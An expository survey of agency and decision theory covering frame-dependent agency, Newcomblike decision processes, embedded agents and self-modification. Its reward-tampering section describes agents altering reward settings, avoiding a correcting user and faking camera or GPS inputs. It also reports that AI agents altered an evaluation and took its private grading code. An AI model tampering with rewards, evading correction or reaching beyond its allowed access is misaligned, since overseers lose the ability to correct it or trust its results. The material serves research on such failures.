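Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, reject judging agency from outside, arguing that predicting a system by attributing goals to it doesn't explain how the system initiates an action. They also object to modelling the agent and its environment as two coupled machines, because nothing in that model distinguishes the agent. They place the boundary inside the system, between a lower level, which contains the neurons, the body and the surroundings, and a higher level with its own laws.

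A higher-level quantity normally can't change unless something at the lower level does, just as the pressure of a gas can't change unless the motion of its molecules does. Ohmura and colleagues accept that such a quantity has no separate influence, so they add a list of symbols that can change by its own rule. The list specifies an equation for the system to satisfy. In their example, X and Y are functions that two neural networks compute, and the equation XY = YX requires that applying them in either order give the same result. The difference between the two sides is an error, and feedback at the lower level adjusts the networks to reduce it. When the higher-level rule rewrites the list, the error changes and the system starts to act. Ohmura and colleagues identify this rule with the "I" that initiates actions.

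An ordinary thermostat has feedback but no rule that changes its target, so it isn't an agent on this account. A thermostat whose own program switched its target between "keep the bedroom warmer than the hall" and "keep them equal" would come closer. Ohmura and colleagues hold that the targets have to be relations such as "warmer than", because a figure like 20 °C relies on a scale that others have agreed on.

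Ohmura and colleagues claim to meet Barandiaran and co-authors' original conditions, although they admit that it isn't yet clear how meaningful goals could arise inside the system. A further difficulty is that the list has to be stored in physical memory. In a model of the whole system, the list is one more variable with its own update rule, and it affects the other variables through the error. The model therefore still consists of two machines joined by an interface, with the boundary further in than usual. Ohmura and colleagues see a real asymmetry between the discrete higher level and the continuous lower level, but a stored symbol is also a pattern of voltages, and whether we call it discrete or continuous depends on the description. Their proposal does describe a mechanism that engineers could build and test, which merely attributing goals to a system doesn't.

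### Relative or arbitrary?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* calls the choices that make up a frame arbitrary, but its argument supports only the weaker conclusion that agency is relative to a frame. Speed is relative without being arbitrary. A seated passenger is at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 kilometres per hour relative to the track. The comparison is imperfect because physics has an exact rule for converting one speed into the other, and nobody has such a rule for agency. The paper leaves a mathematical definition of frames to later work. Still, agency would be arbitrary only if every frame were as good as every other, and there are several ways to rank frames.

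We can rule out the zero reward by its predictions alone. If all actions are equally good, a rational thermostat might as well choose by tossing a coin, so the zero reward gives any particular record of 20 actions a probability of about one in a million. The goal of keeping the room mild gives the correct record a probability of 1. McGregor and colleagues' contrived goal, to do exactly what the thermostat does, also predicts perfectly, but it isn't simple. Stating it requires writing out the thermostat's whole rule, and we could use that rule to predict the actions without mentioning a goal.

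Experiments can separate attributions that prediction and simplicity leave level. Suppose again that a cooler replaces the heater.

| Goal | Chance of the correct 20-step record | Predicted rule with a cooler |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero reward) | About 1 in 1,000,000 | No prediction |
| "Do exactly what this thermostat does" | 1 | Unchanged |
| "Keep the room mild" | 1 | Reversed |

The second row is right about the finished thermostat, and the third is right about the thermostat together with its designers. So the experiment doesn't identify one true goal for "the thermostat". But once we have said what the system includes and which changes we care about, the answer is no longer for us to choose, and the experiment refutes particular claims about that system.

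Virgo and colleagues mention other ways to choose: studying every possible division, goal and strategy together; scoring them numerically; or favouring the goal of continuing to exist, an idea from theories of living systems. This last approach gives an organism a natural goal, but it wouldn't give a thermostat the goal of keeping a room mild, because the thermostat lasts just as well in a cold room. For an artificial system, the designer's specification is often the obvious basis for choosing, and in an MDP that specification is the reward.

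None of these rankings guarantees a unique winner. The observer must decide how to weigh simplicity against accuracy, and an engineer who repairs thermostats needs a different frame from a tenant who wants to be warm. For the tenant, "it wants the room mild" is a good effective theory. It predicts what the thermostat will do when someone opens a window, without any knowledge of the wiring, but it fails where the heater stops heating. If the thermostat could learn to reverse its rule, the theory would also work in houses with a cooler.

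## What if the environment responds to the policy itself?

If something in the environment can predict the agent, what happens next may depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. For example, a tenant who can predict when a thermostat will turn on the heater can open a window beforehand. An MDP leaves out this dependence because its transition probabilities P(s′|s,a) are the same whatever policy produced the action.

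*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car. Suppose its makers run a trial in which they choose at random each day whether the car drives carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same every day. The trial may well show that careful driving prevents enough accidents to be worth the extra time. The makers then install the careful style in every car. Once other drivers know this, they cut the cars off and refuse to give way. Journeys take much longer than in the trial, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The change in policy has changed the consequences of the same action, driving carefully.

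We can sometimes fix such a model by enlarging the state. If other drivers respond only to what they have seen the cars do, the state can include their current expectations, which past actions affect as they do any other part of the state. This doesn't work if the environment responds to what the agent would do but hasn't yet done. For example, a predictor may have read the agent's program. A copy of the agent will make the same choice as the agent, even if the two have never interacted. Another learner may adapt to what it expects the agent to do next.

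Bell and colleagues call their more general model a Newcomblike decision process. It replaces P(s′|s,a) with a transition function T(s,a,π) and lets the reward depend on π too.

### Newcomb's problem

The name comes from a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces an opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000. It can take either the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and otherwise left it empty.

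Suppose the predictor runs the agent's program once, with fresh random numbers, and fills the opaque box if the program one-boxes in that run. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, the box is full with probability p, whichever action the agent then takes.

| p | Average from one-boxing | Average from two-boxing | Average return of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
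| 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 | $900,100 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in every row, but the policy's return rises with p. A program that learns the values of actions compares them within a row, finds that two-boxing pays more, and lowers p. Both averages then fall, but two-boxing still looks better by $1,000, so the program keeps lowering p until it reaches 0, where it earns $1,000 instead of $1,000,000.

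Calculus shows what the program overlooks. Let q₁ and q₂ be the average rewards from one-boxing and two-boxing, both of which depend on p. The return of the policy is J = pq₁ + (1 − p)q₂, and its slope is

dJ/dp = [q₁ − q₂] + [p·dq₁/dp + (1 − p)·dq₂/dp] = −1,000 + 1,000,000.

The first bracket is the effect of choosing one-boxing more often while the environment stays the same. The second is the effect of the policy on the environment, which an MDP assumes to be zero. In this problem the effect is not zero, so the same action yields different payoffs under different policies, and the problem fails the invariance test.

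Bell and colleagues point out that most versions of the puzzle have a predictor that forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, which an ordinary MDP can describe. With 90 percent accuracy, the opaque box is full 90 percent of the time when the agent one-boxes and 10 percent of the time when it two-boxes, whatever its policy. One-boxing then averages $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000, so an agent that learns action values one-boxes. It makes no difference that the prediction came first, because P(s′|s,a) describes only how often each outcome occurs with each action. Bell and colleagues consider the sampling version more realistic for AI systems. Someone with a program's source code can work out the probabilities of its actions but may be unable to predict its random numbers.

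### Where learning can settle

In Newcomb's problem, p = 0 is the only policy that gives the learner no reason to change. Decision theorists call such a policy ratifiable. Let q_π(a|s) be the expected return from action a in state s when the environment responds to π and the agent follows π afterwards. A policy is strongly ratifiable if

π(a|s) > 0 implies q_π(a|s) = maxₐ′ q_π(a′|s).

Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner's policy converges, it converges to one that is strongly ratifiable in every state the learner keeps visiting. The theorem requires that the learner become greedy, meaning that its chance of choosing an action with the highest estimated value approaches 1, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. Standard methods such as Q-learning meet the second condition if they never stop exploring, their learning rates are suitable, and the environment depends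 continuously on the policy.

A learner that stops exploring can settle on a wider range of policies. Its final policy only has to be weakly ratifiable, which means that all the actions it takes have equal value. Every deterministic policy meets this condition, including one-boxing. An agent that never learns what two-boxing pays can therefore settle on one-boxing and receive the million dollars.

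If the environment changes continuously with the policy, at least one strongly ratifiable policy exists, but it may not be a good one. Suppose two players run the same policy and each earns 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. "Always a", "always b" and "a with probability 1/3" are all ratifiable, so a learner could get stuck on "always b" and earn half the possible reward.

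A learner may also be unable to reach the ratifiable policy. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death predicts whether a traveller will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and goes to the same city. The traveller earns a reward of 10 for surviving. If Death predicts by sampling the traveller's policy, the only ratifiable policy is to toss a fair coin, which is also the best policy and earns 5 on average. But the common ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimated value, except when it occasionally explores at random. It never gives the two cities equal probability, so it can't converge here.

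The frequencies of the learner's actions might still converge. Bell and colleagues show that for learners of this type, in problems with one state, if two actions both have positive long-run frequencies, then always taking one must give the same reward as always taking the other. Always going to Damascus and always going to Aleppo both give a reward of 0, so the learner could spend half its days in each city. Its average reward would still be close to 0, because on any given day its policy chooses one city with near certainty, and Death samples from that day's policy.

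Softmax learners do better because they can mix actions. They take each action with a probability that rises with its estimated value, and they become greedier as a "temperature" parameter falls over time. Bell and colleagues tested them on a version of the problem in which being caught in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5. The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. The learners reliably found this policy as long as the temperature fell slowly enough.

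For other problems even this fails. Bell and colleagues constructed one with three actions where the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability. A softmax learner that comes close to this policy tends to move away again, and they prove that its policy almost surely never converges. They also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with the same action probabilities as the learner, with a reward of 1 for a win and −10 for a loss. The ε-greedy learners kept switching between actions, in longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues conjecture that neither softmax nor ε-greedy learners converge in this game, but they have no proof.

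Some of these problems resemble games in which one player commits to a strategy and another responds. Game theorists normally assume that the second player chooses their best response. A Newcomblike decision process allows any response, so it can model drivers who don't reason carefully about rare crashes.

### Making the policy the action

We can restore the MDP by treating the choice of policy as the action. In Newcomb's problem the new action is a number p, and the environment returns 1,000 + 999,000p dollars on average. The outcome again depends only on the action, so a learner that compares values of p will find p = 1. In a problem with many states, the agent chooses the whole policy at the start and keeps to it.

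The repair makes learning much harder. With 20 states and two actions in each, an ordinary learner estimates 40 action values, but there are 2²⁰, or about a million, deterministic policies to compare, and infinitely many that randomise. Each run gives only one total return for the whole policy and doesn't show which actions were responsible. The usual shortcut, Bellman's equation for the best policy, no longer holds. Even with one state, chance can hide the differences between policies. At p = 0.50 and p = 0.51, the average returns differ by about $10,000, but the standard deviation of a single round's return is about $500,000. It takes about 20,000 rounds at each value of p for the difference to be twice its standard error.

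Bell and colleagues mention that these demands could be reduced by training a function that predicts the return from a description of the policy and can generalise to similar policies. They leave open how practical this is. They also expect most real problems to be only partly Newcomblike, so ordinary methods with some correction may be good enough. For example, most of what surrounds a self-driving car responds only to how the car moves.

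The same problem can return if a predictor responds to how the agent chose its policy. For example, it might fill the box only for agents that decided to one-box without calculating the reward. We would then have to treat the choice of a learning algorithm as the action.

In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) test an agent's self-reflection with environments that simulate the agent. They argue that an agent needs to reflect on itself to do well on average across many such environments, so its scores can measure this ability.

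### An infra-Bayesian implementation

Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory for agents whose hypotheses don't include the true environment. Where such an agent has no basis for assigning probabilities, it considers a set of hypotheses and chooses the policy with the best expected reward under the worst of them. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working version, for problems with one state and finitely many outcomes.

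Their Newcomb's problem has $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. A predictor with accuracy α reads the policy and predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The average return is therefore

10[p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p),

which rises with p if 10(2α − 1) > 1, or α > 0.55. The agent one-boxed above this accuracy and two-boxed below it, as it should. With the same approach it also found the best policies in Death in Damascus and the coordination game.

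The agent succeeded here because it compared whole policies from a list of candidates, which is the repair described above. Pessimism contributed little, since the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy and so had nothing to learn and no worst case to guard against.

Pessimism did matter in another of Aryal and colleagues' experiments, where the environment didn't respond to the policy. The agent chose between two options that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 or 0.7. In "risky" worlds, the option more likely to give this reward also had a small chance of a penalty of 1,000.

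| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best policy it could follow if it knew the true world. Caution protected the agent against a badly wrong prior, but in mostly safe worlds the cautious agent's median regret was about a hundred times that of a Bayesian agent with the right prior.

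### Should the agent take both boxes?

Philosophers disagree about whether one-boxing is rational. Causal decision theorists say it isn't, because they judge an action by what it causes. The contents of the boxes are already fixed, and whatever they are, taking both yields $1,000 more. This argument is most convincing when the predictor relies on things that the agent's reasoning can't affect, such as age and education. If we then persuaded everyone to two-box, the predictions would stay the same and everyone who switched would be $1,000 richer.

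Evidential decision theorists judge an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. The agent can foresee that, with an accurate predictor, people who one-box generally leave much richer than people who two-box. But its own action is evidence about the box only if it is unsure of its policy. Suppose it considers every value of p equally likely. One-boxing then suggests that p is high, so the chance of a full box is 2/3 after one-boxing and 1/3 after two-boxing. This makes one-boxing worth about $667,000 and two-boxing about $334,000. An agent that knows its p exactly learns nothing from its own action, so it will two-box if it judges actions one at a time.

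Evidential reasoning can also go wrong when an action and an outcome share a cause. Suppose a gene makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Giving up smoking would be evidence that a person lacks the gene, but it would not change their genes.

Policy-selecting theorists choose the policy the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. They can point out that a programmer who installs p = 1 before the predictor runs the program causes the opaque box to be full, so even a causal theorist would install it. They can also recommend a coin toss in Death in Damascus. The objection is that, once the box is full, the agent passes up a guaranteed $1,000. The theorists can reply that an agent disposed to take the extra $1,000 at that point would have found the opaque box empty.

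Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, makes the comparison precise by supposing that a policymaker could impose one theory on everybody. Let x be the small prize and z the large one, and let Δ be how much more often the predictor expects two-boxing when people follow causal rather than evidential theory. If the predictor is accurate enough for evidential agents to one-box, causal theory earns more exactly when

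Δ < x/z.

With the usual prizes, x/z is 0.001, so causal theory loses if imposing it changes even one prediction in 500. If the theory has no effect on the prediction, it wins by $1,000. The same rule gives the infra-Bayesian agent's threshold, with Δ = 2α − 1 and x/z = 0.1.

Causal decision theorists may still have reason to one-box. The sampling predictor runs the agent's program, so an agent facing the boxes can't be sure whether it is in the predictor's test run. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) works out the consequences. If the agent is in the test run, one-boxing causes a gain of $1,000,000. If it isn't, one-boxing costs $1,000. With equal odds, one-boxing is better by $499,500 on average.

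Cooper and colleagues extend this to predictors and twins that don't simulate the agent. If the rest of the world's response is a differentiable function of the policy, a causal decision theorist with suitable beliefs about which copy they are can always accept the policy that is best in advance, though they may also accept others. If the response can jump, there are problems where no reasonable beliefs of this kind make that policy acceptable.

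For a modeller, much of the disagreement depends on which change we have in mind. If we replace the program before the predictor runs it, the last column of the table for Newcomb's problem gives the result. If we override the agent's choice after the predictor has filled the box, we compare the two middle columns. Both predictions are correct, but an MDP built from action values contains only the second.

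### Beliefs about oneself and the world together

An agent that is unsure of its own policy can learn about the environment from its own actions. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of agents that do this systematically. An embedded Bayesian agent has beliefs about which universe it is in, whereas an ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about which environment it is in. A universe λ consists of a policy π for the agent and an environment ν. The embedded agent predicts both its actions and its observations, and updates its beliefs on both.

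Each universe still factorises into a policy and an environment, but the agent's beliefs about the two needn't be independent. Meulemans and colleagues call the beliefs decoupled if the prior w satisfies w(π,ν) = w(π)w(ν) for every policy π and environment ν, and coupled otherwise. An agent with decoupled beliefs behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent, while one with coupled beliefs reasons evidentially.

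The main example is a prisoner's dilemma between identical agents. Each player earns 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 3 and the other earns nothing. A causal reasoner concludes that defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does.

Now suppose an agent thinks there is a chance β that the other player is an exact copy, who will make the same choice. Otherwise, the other player cooperates with some probability c, regardless of what the agent does. The expected rewards are

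- 2[β + (1 − β)c] for cooperating
- 1 + 2(1 − β)c for defecting.

The difference is 2β − 1, so the agent should cooperate if a copy is more likely than not, whatever the value of c.

Agents may have to discover that they are copies of each other. In Meulemans and colleagues' repeated version, each agent cares only about the present round, so neither cooperates to build a reputation. Each starts with a probability α that the other is its copy, and expects that if it is not, its policy was drawn independently from the same range of policies. Copies always make the same move, so each matching move is evidence that the other agent is a copy. If m is the prior probability that a policy would have produced the moves so far, the odds of a copy are α to (1 − α)m. For example, if α is 0.1 and m halves with each of the first four rounds, the odds of a copy after those rounds are 16 to 9.

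| Rounds of mutual defection | Chance of a copy | Expected gain from cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | −0.80 |
| 1 | 18% | −0.64 |
| 2 | 31% | −0.38 |
| 3 | 47% | −0.06 |
| 4 | 64% | +0.28 |

The agents defect four times and then cooperate forever.

In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Mutual cooperation doesn't meet this condition, but it can be an embedded equilibrium, which Meulemans and colleagues define without assuming that the others' strategies stay fixed. Each agent's policy must still be a best response. The agent uses the true probabilities of what follows for actions that its policy sometimes takes. For actions that its policy never takes, it uses a dependency distribution q, which describes how the other agents' policies are related to its own. If the twins always cooperate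 and q allows only matching moves, defecting would mean that the other twin defects too. Each would then get 1 instead of 2, so cooperation is an embedded equilibrium.

The result therefore depends on q. If q leaves the other agents' policies fixed, the definition reduces to the Nash equilibrium. A researcher who trains all agents with shared parameters has a good reason to choose a q in which the agents' moves match, but two strangers may not agree on a q.

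Meulemans and colleagues prove that in repeated games, embedded Bayesian agents come arbitrarily close to a subjective version of this equilibrium, in which each agent responds to its own beliefs and its experience doesn't contradict them. If all the agents have the same beliefs about joint play, their behaviour also comes close to that of an embedded equilibrium. In more general environments, with hidden information and unknown rewards, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective equilibrium for some beliefs, because an agent may be convinced that any other action would be disastrous and so never try one.

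These convergence results require each agent to give some probability to the true universe. This is hard to arrange because that universe contains agents reasoning about one another. Adding a first agent's policy to a second agent's hypotheses changes the second agent's best policy, which the first agent must then consider. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this circularity with an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the device. Their universal agents are therefore theoretical ideals rather than designs for software.

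### Why simplicity links agent and environment

Meulemans and colleagues argue that coupled beliefs follow from Occam's razor and are not an arbitrary assumption in favour of cooperation. A Solomonoff prior gives a universe a weight of about 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length in bits of its shortest description. If two agents are alike, we can describe one and add "the other is the same", which is shorter than describing two unrelated agents.

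Suppose a policy takes 100 bits to describe and the instruction to copy it takes 10. A universe with two copies takes 110 bits and one with two unrelated agents takes 200. Meulemans and colleagues measure the link between policy and environment by

S = log₂ [w(π,ν) / (w(π)w(ν))].

If π and ν each have a weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ on their own, S is about 90 bits for the universe with copies. One can prove that a Solomonoff prior is always coupled and that it includes universes with arbitrarily large S, whichever programming language we use to measure length.

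They also suggest that the shorter description justifies a large α, but comparing one universe with another doesn't show this, because α depends on the total weight of each kind of universe. Our example has 2¹⁰⁰ possible policies, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ universes with copies and 2²⁰⁰ with independently chosen agents. The universes with copies have a total weight of 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻¹¹⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰, and those with independently chosen agents have a total weight of 2²⁰⁰ × 2⁻²⁰⁰ = 1, so α is about one in a thousand. A language with a shorter instruction for copying would give a larger α.

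Repeated matches can make up for a small α, but only if few policies would have produced them by chance. "Always defect" is a very simple policy, so a simplicity prior gives it substantial weight. If that weight is 1/32, then m never falls below 1/32, and agents with an α of 1/33 or less will defect forever, even though they are identical.

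## What if the environment can change the agent?

The predictor in Newcomb's problem reads the agent's program but doesn't alter it. Real environments can also change the agent. A power surge can corrupt a robot's memory, dust can cover its camera, and an engineer can install an update. An MDP leaves out such events because P(s′|s,a) updates only the environment's state, while the policy π stays the same.

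### A player and an inhabitant

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about his own brain, because it isn't in the game. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to improve, with no screen or controller between her and it. She is smaller than the world, can change herself, and is made of the same materials as everything else.

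An MDP describes Alexei's situation. Demski and Garrabrant sort Emmy's difficulties into four overlapping problems, each of which undermines an assumption of the MDP.

| Problem | Emmy's difficulty | Assumption of the MDP that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Her choice is one more fact about the world | P gives a result for every action, including those the agent never takes |
| Embedded world-models | Her model of the world has to fit inside her | The agent is outside the state and can use the whole of P in its planning |
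| Robust delegation | Her later selves may have different abilities and goals | One policy and one reward function apply throughout |
| Subsystem alignment | Her own parts may pursue goals of their own | The agent is a single rule with a single return to maximise |

Even trivial choices become difficult for decision theory. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants only money. It knows its own program and how the world works, and it searches for proofs about what each choice would yield. If it finds a proof that the $5 bill yields more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time to search, it finds such a proof and takes the $5.

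The reason is that in logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So if the agent takes the $5, the statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true. Let C be the claim that taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields $0. If C has a proof, the agent will find it and take the $5, which makes C true. Löb's theorem states that if we can prove "a proof of C would make C true", we can prove C. So C has a proof, and the agent takes the $5 because of it.

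An agent that acts on the shortest relevant proof, instead of taking the $10 only by default, does take the $10 here, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that in a less predictable world the misleading proof can be the shorter one. Replacing proofs with probabilities doesn't solve the problem either, because if the agent is certain that it won't take an action, the probability of any outcome given that action is 0/0.

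In an MDP, the modeller avoids all this by specifying the transition probabilities P for every action. Demski and Garrabrant note that if we can try out different agents in a problem, we have already divided the world into an agent and a remainder with "a hole for the agent", and that making this division is most of the work.

Emmy's model has to leave things out, so none of her hypotheses about the world is exactly true, and Bayesian learning may never settle on one. Suppose a learner considers only two hypotheses about a fair coin: that it lands heads 40 percent of the time, or that it lands heads 60 percent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds of the 60 percent hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. As the tosses continue, the learner becomes nearly certain of one false hypothesis, then of the other, and keeps switching between them forever.

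Emmy's future self is another part of her environment, and she has to trust it without knowing exactly what it will do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2014) summarises work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how such trust can go wrong. In one model based on formal logic, an agent that reasons naively about its later versions can put off an important task forever, because each version relies on the next one to do it.

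### An agent that the world can rewrite

Miles (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*, lists conditions that reinforcement learning normally depends on. Among them are that nothing can destroy the agent, change its sensors, actuators or learning algorithm, or corrupt its reward. The thesis proposes a model that drops most of these conditions. An agent consists of a "brain", a set of actions and a set of sensors. At each step the brain receives a reward and some perceptions, and it returns an action and an updated version of itself. The transition function then gives

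T(state, agents, actions) = (new state, new agents).

The environment can therefore add, remove or alter agents. Because T also updates the agents, the whole model is a closed system and runs as a Markov chain. This freedom also allows models that make no sense. For example, if two agents each have a sensor that returns the output of the other's sensor, neither output has a definite value.

In the main test, an agent walks around a 10-by-10 grid and earns a reward of 1 whenever it reaches a goal. One square contains whisky, and an agent that steps on it makes 90 percent of its moves at random from then on. Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for its actions, couldn't avoid the whisky. It estimates each action's value as if it would choose the best action at every later step, so the table doesn't reflect the harm that random moves do.

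Miles proposes an algorithm called just-copy-it. When the agent finds an action that would modify it, the agent creates a copy of itself and has the copy take that action. The agent then stands still for a fixed period while it records the copy's rewards, and afterward deletes the copy. If the copy earned more per step than the original had earned before, the original accepts the modification too. The rest of the time, the agent uses Q-learning but chooses only among safe actions.

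Just-copy-it did well with the whisky, although in one run the copy happened to earn more after drinking it, so the original drank it too. When Miles added "java", which lowers the share of random moves to 5 percent, ordinary Q-learning learned to drink the java and avoid the whisky. It could recover because the whisky hadn't damaged its table. Q-learning failed with "soap", which erases the table, but just-copy-it learned to avoid the soap.

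In another test, which resembles a real computer, the agent earns rewards by sorting files, but some files are programs that change the agent. One gives the agent a better sorting method, another removes all its sorting methods, and a third erases its table. A Q-learning agent that could run these programs lost its ability to sort and earned nothing. One that couldn't run them did fairly well with its original method. Just-copy-it ran the useful program and avoided the harmful ones.

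However, the new algorithm's sensors gave it extra information about which actions would modify it and how much reward its copy received. Miles argues that plain Q-learning couldn't have made good use of this information. The fixed trial period is a more serious limitation. The agent refused a camera with a wider view because the camera made its table too large to learn during the trial, and it would accept a bomb that takes a million steps to explode. Copying also wouldn't help if the soap erased the original's memory along with the copy's.

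In this model, rewards arrive through a channel from outside the agent's world, and no action by any agent can alter that channel.

### When actions reach the reward

The textbook boundary rule places rewards in the environment, but the agent's actions may still reach the computer that calculates them. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this possibility with causal diagrams. In an ordinary MDP, an action affects later rewards only through the state:

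action → next state → reward.

If the reward function is a program stored in the world, its settings Θ can change as well. This adds another path:

action → Θ → reward.

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and doing so would increase its observed reward. Influencing a variable can be an instrumental goal only if the diagram has a path from an action to a reward that passes through the variable. A diagram can therefore rule out a reason for tampering but can't show that one exists, because an arrow means only that one variable may influence another.

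In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds and no rocks, but the initial settings reward rocks. The settings are corrected if the agent passes the user, and the agent can also change them itself by standing on two special squares. The observed reward is

R = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area),

where each setting is +1 or −1. A standard agent sets both to +1 and collects everything. Each rock it delivers then raises the observed reward by 1 and lowers the intended reward by 1.

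We can remove the incentive to tamper by changing what the agent maximises, for example by having it evaluate all future states with the current settings. An action can't change the settings that were in force when the agent chose it, so the path through Θ disappears. Later settings will still affect the agent's later behaviour, and the result depends on whether its plans account for this.

| What the agent maximises | What it does |
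|---|---|
| Reward under whatever settings are in force at each later step | Sets both to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Reward under the present settings, allowing for the effect of new settings on its later behaviour | Avoids the user and the special squares, and collects rocks |
| Reward under the present settings, planning as if it will always act on them | Leaves the special squares alone, lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |
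| Reward under the intended settings, which it tries to learn | Goes to the user as soon as possible, if it trusts the correction, and then collects diamonds |

These solutions assume that the settings affect the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the settings, the agent may want to change them to convince others that it will cooperate.

An agent can also falsify the input to its reward function without changing the function itself. A self-driving car might exploit a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived, or a diamond-collecting robot might tape pictures of diamonds to its camera. One remedy is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation, since an agent that plans well needs to keep track of where the diamonds really are. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly.

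Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2021 that existing agents were mostly incapable of serious tampering. In July 2026, according to OpenAI, several AI agents changed the settings of an evaluation and retrieved its private grading code.

In a standard MDP, we can't distinguish tampering from legitimate ways of earning reward. The special squares in the example are ordinary parts of the state, and standing on them is a good way to earn reward. To call it tampering, we have to specify which part of the state is the reward function and how the designers meant the agent to behave around it.

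### The assumption of a fixed policy

An MDP's agent can have memory and can learn, but its policy, the rule that governs everything it does, stays fixed while the environment changes.

People can make this assumption about themselves. Suppose someone has a tedious job to do, and each day there is a 50 percent chance that they do it. If that never changes, the chance that they still haven't done it after ten days is 0.1 percent. But delay can become a habit. If each delay halves the chance that they do the job the next day, there is a 29 percent chance that they never do it.

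A program that infers people's goals from their behaviour can make a similar mistake. Suppose a child spends one year practising the piano and the next playing football. If the program assumes that preferences never change, it may conclude that the child likes both equally and predict equal time for each in the third year. A simpler explanation is that the child has lost interest in the piano.

An agent can also drop the assumption about itself, as the embedded agents of Meulemans and colleagues do when they predict their own learning.

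We can represent changes to the agent explicitly in a POMDP by adding internal states. A Cartesian world model is a POMDP without rewards in which the environment and the agent each have a state, and four maps connect these states.

| Map | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Environment state and latest action | Observation |
| Orient | Observation and internal state | New internal state |
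| Decide | Internal state | Action |
| Execute | Environment state and action | New environment state |

Because the model has no built-in reward, we can consider agents that value different parts of it. An agent that values certain internal states may rewire itself, and one that values certain observations may put a screen in front of its camera. An agent that values only states of the environment has no reason to do either unless it helps bring about those states.

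However, the maps stay fixed, and the environment affects the internal state only through observations. If a power surge wipes the agent's memory, we have to model the surge as an observation that the agent responds to by forgetting everything. This predicts the right outcome, but it describes damage to the agent as part of the agent's own rule.

### Moving the agent into the state

The standard reply to all these problems is to move anything that can change into the environment's state. This worked for the battery that had once run flat. To see how far it works for the agent, consider a robot with a memory m, a neural network whose parameters θ determine how it acts, and a register that holds its latest reward.

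Moving the reward register into the environment causes little difficulty. Its contents become part of s, and P then includes the ways actions can alter them. The modeller can still choose any policy. But if the model's reward is still whatever the register holds, the best policy may be to tamper with the register. To avoid this, the modeller has to calculate the reward from something else.

Moving the memory changes the policy's role. The policy can now read m and request a change w, but the environment determines what happens to m:

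P(s′,m′|s,m,a,w).

The effect of soap is then an ordinary transition that leaves m′ blank, whatever w was. The modeller can still compare policies by comparing values of θ.

Moving the parameters takes away that choice. The agent shrinks to a fixed update rule,

F(a,w,θ̂|o,m,θ),

which reads the observation, memory and parameters, and returns an action, a request to change the memory and proposed new parameters θ̂. Two robots with different networks now have the same policy F and merely start in different states. Looking for a better network means looking for a better initial state.

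F is also code on a chip, and a surge can damage that too. If we move F into the state, no policy remains. With z as the state of everything, we have only the closed chain K(z′|z), and the Bellman equation becomes

v(z) = Σ_z′ K(z′|z) [r(z,z′) + γv(z′)].

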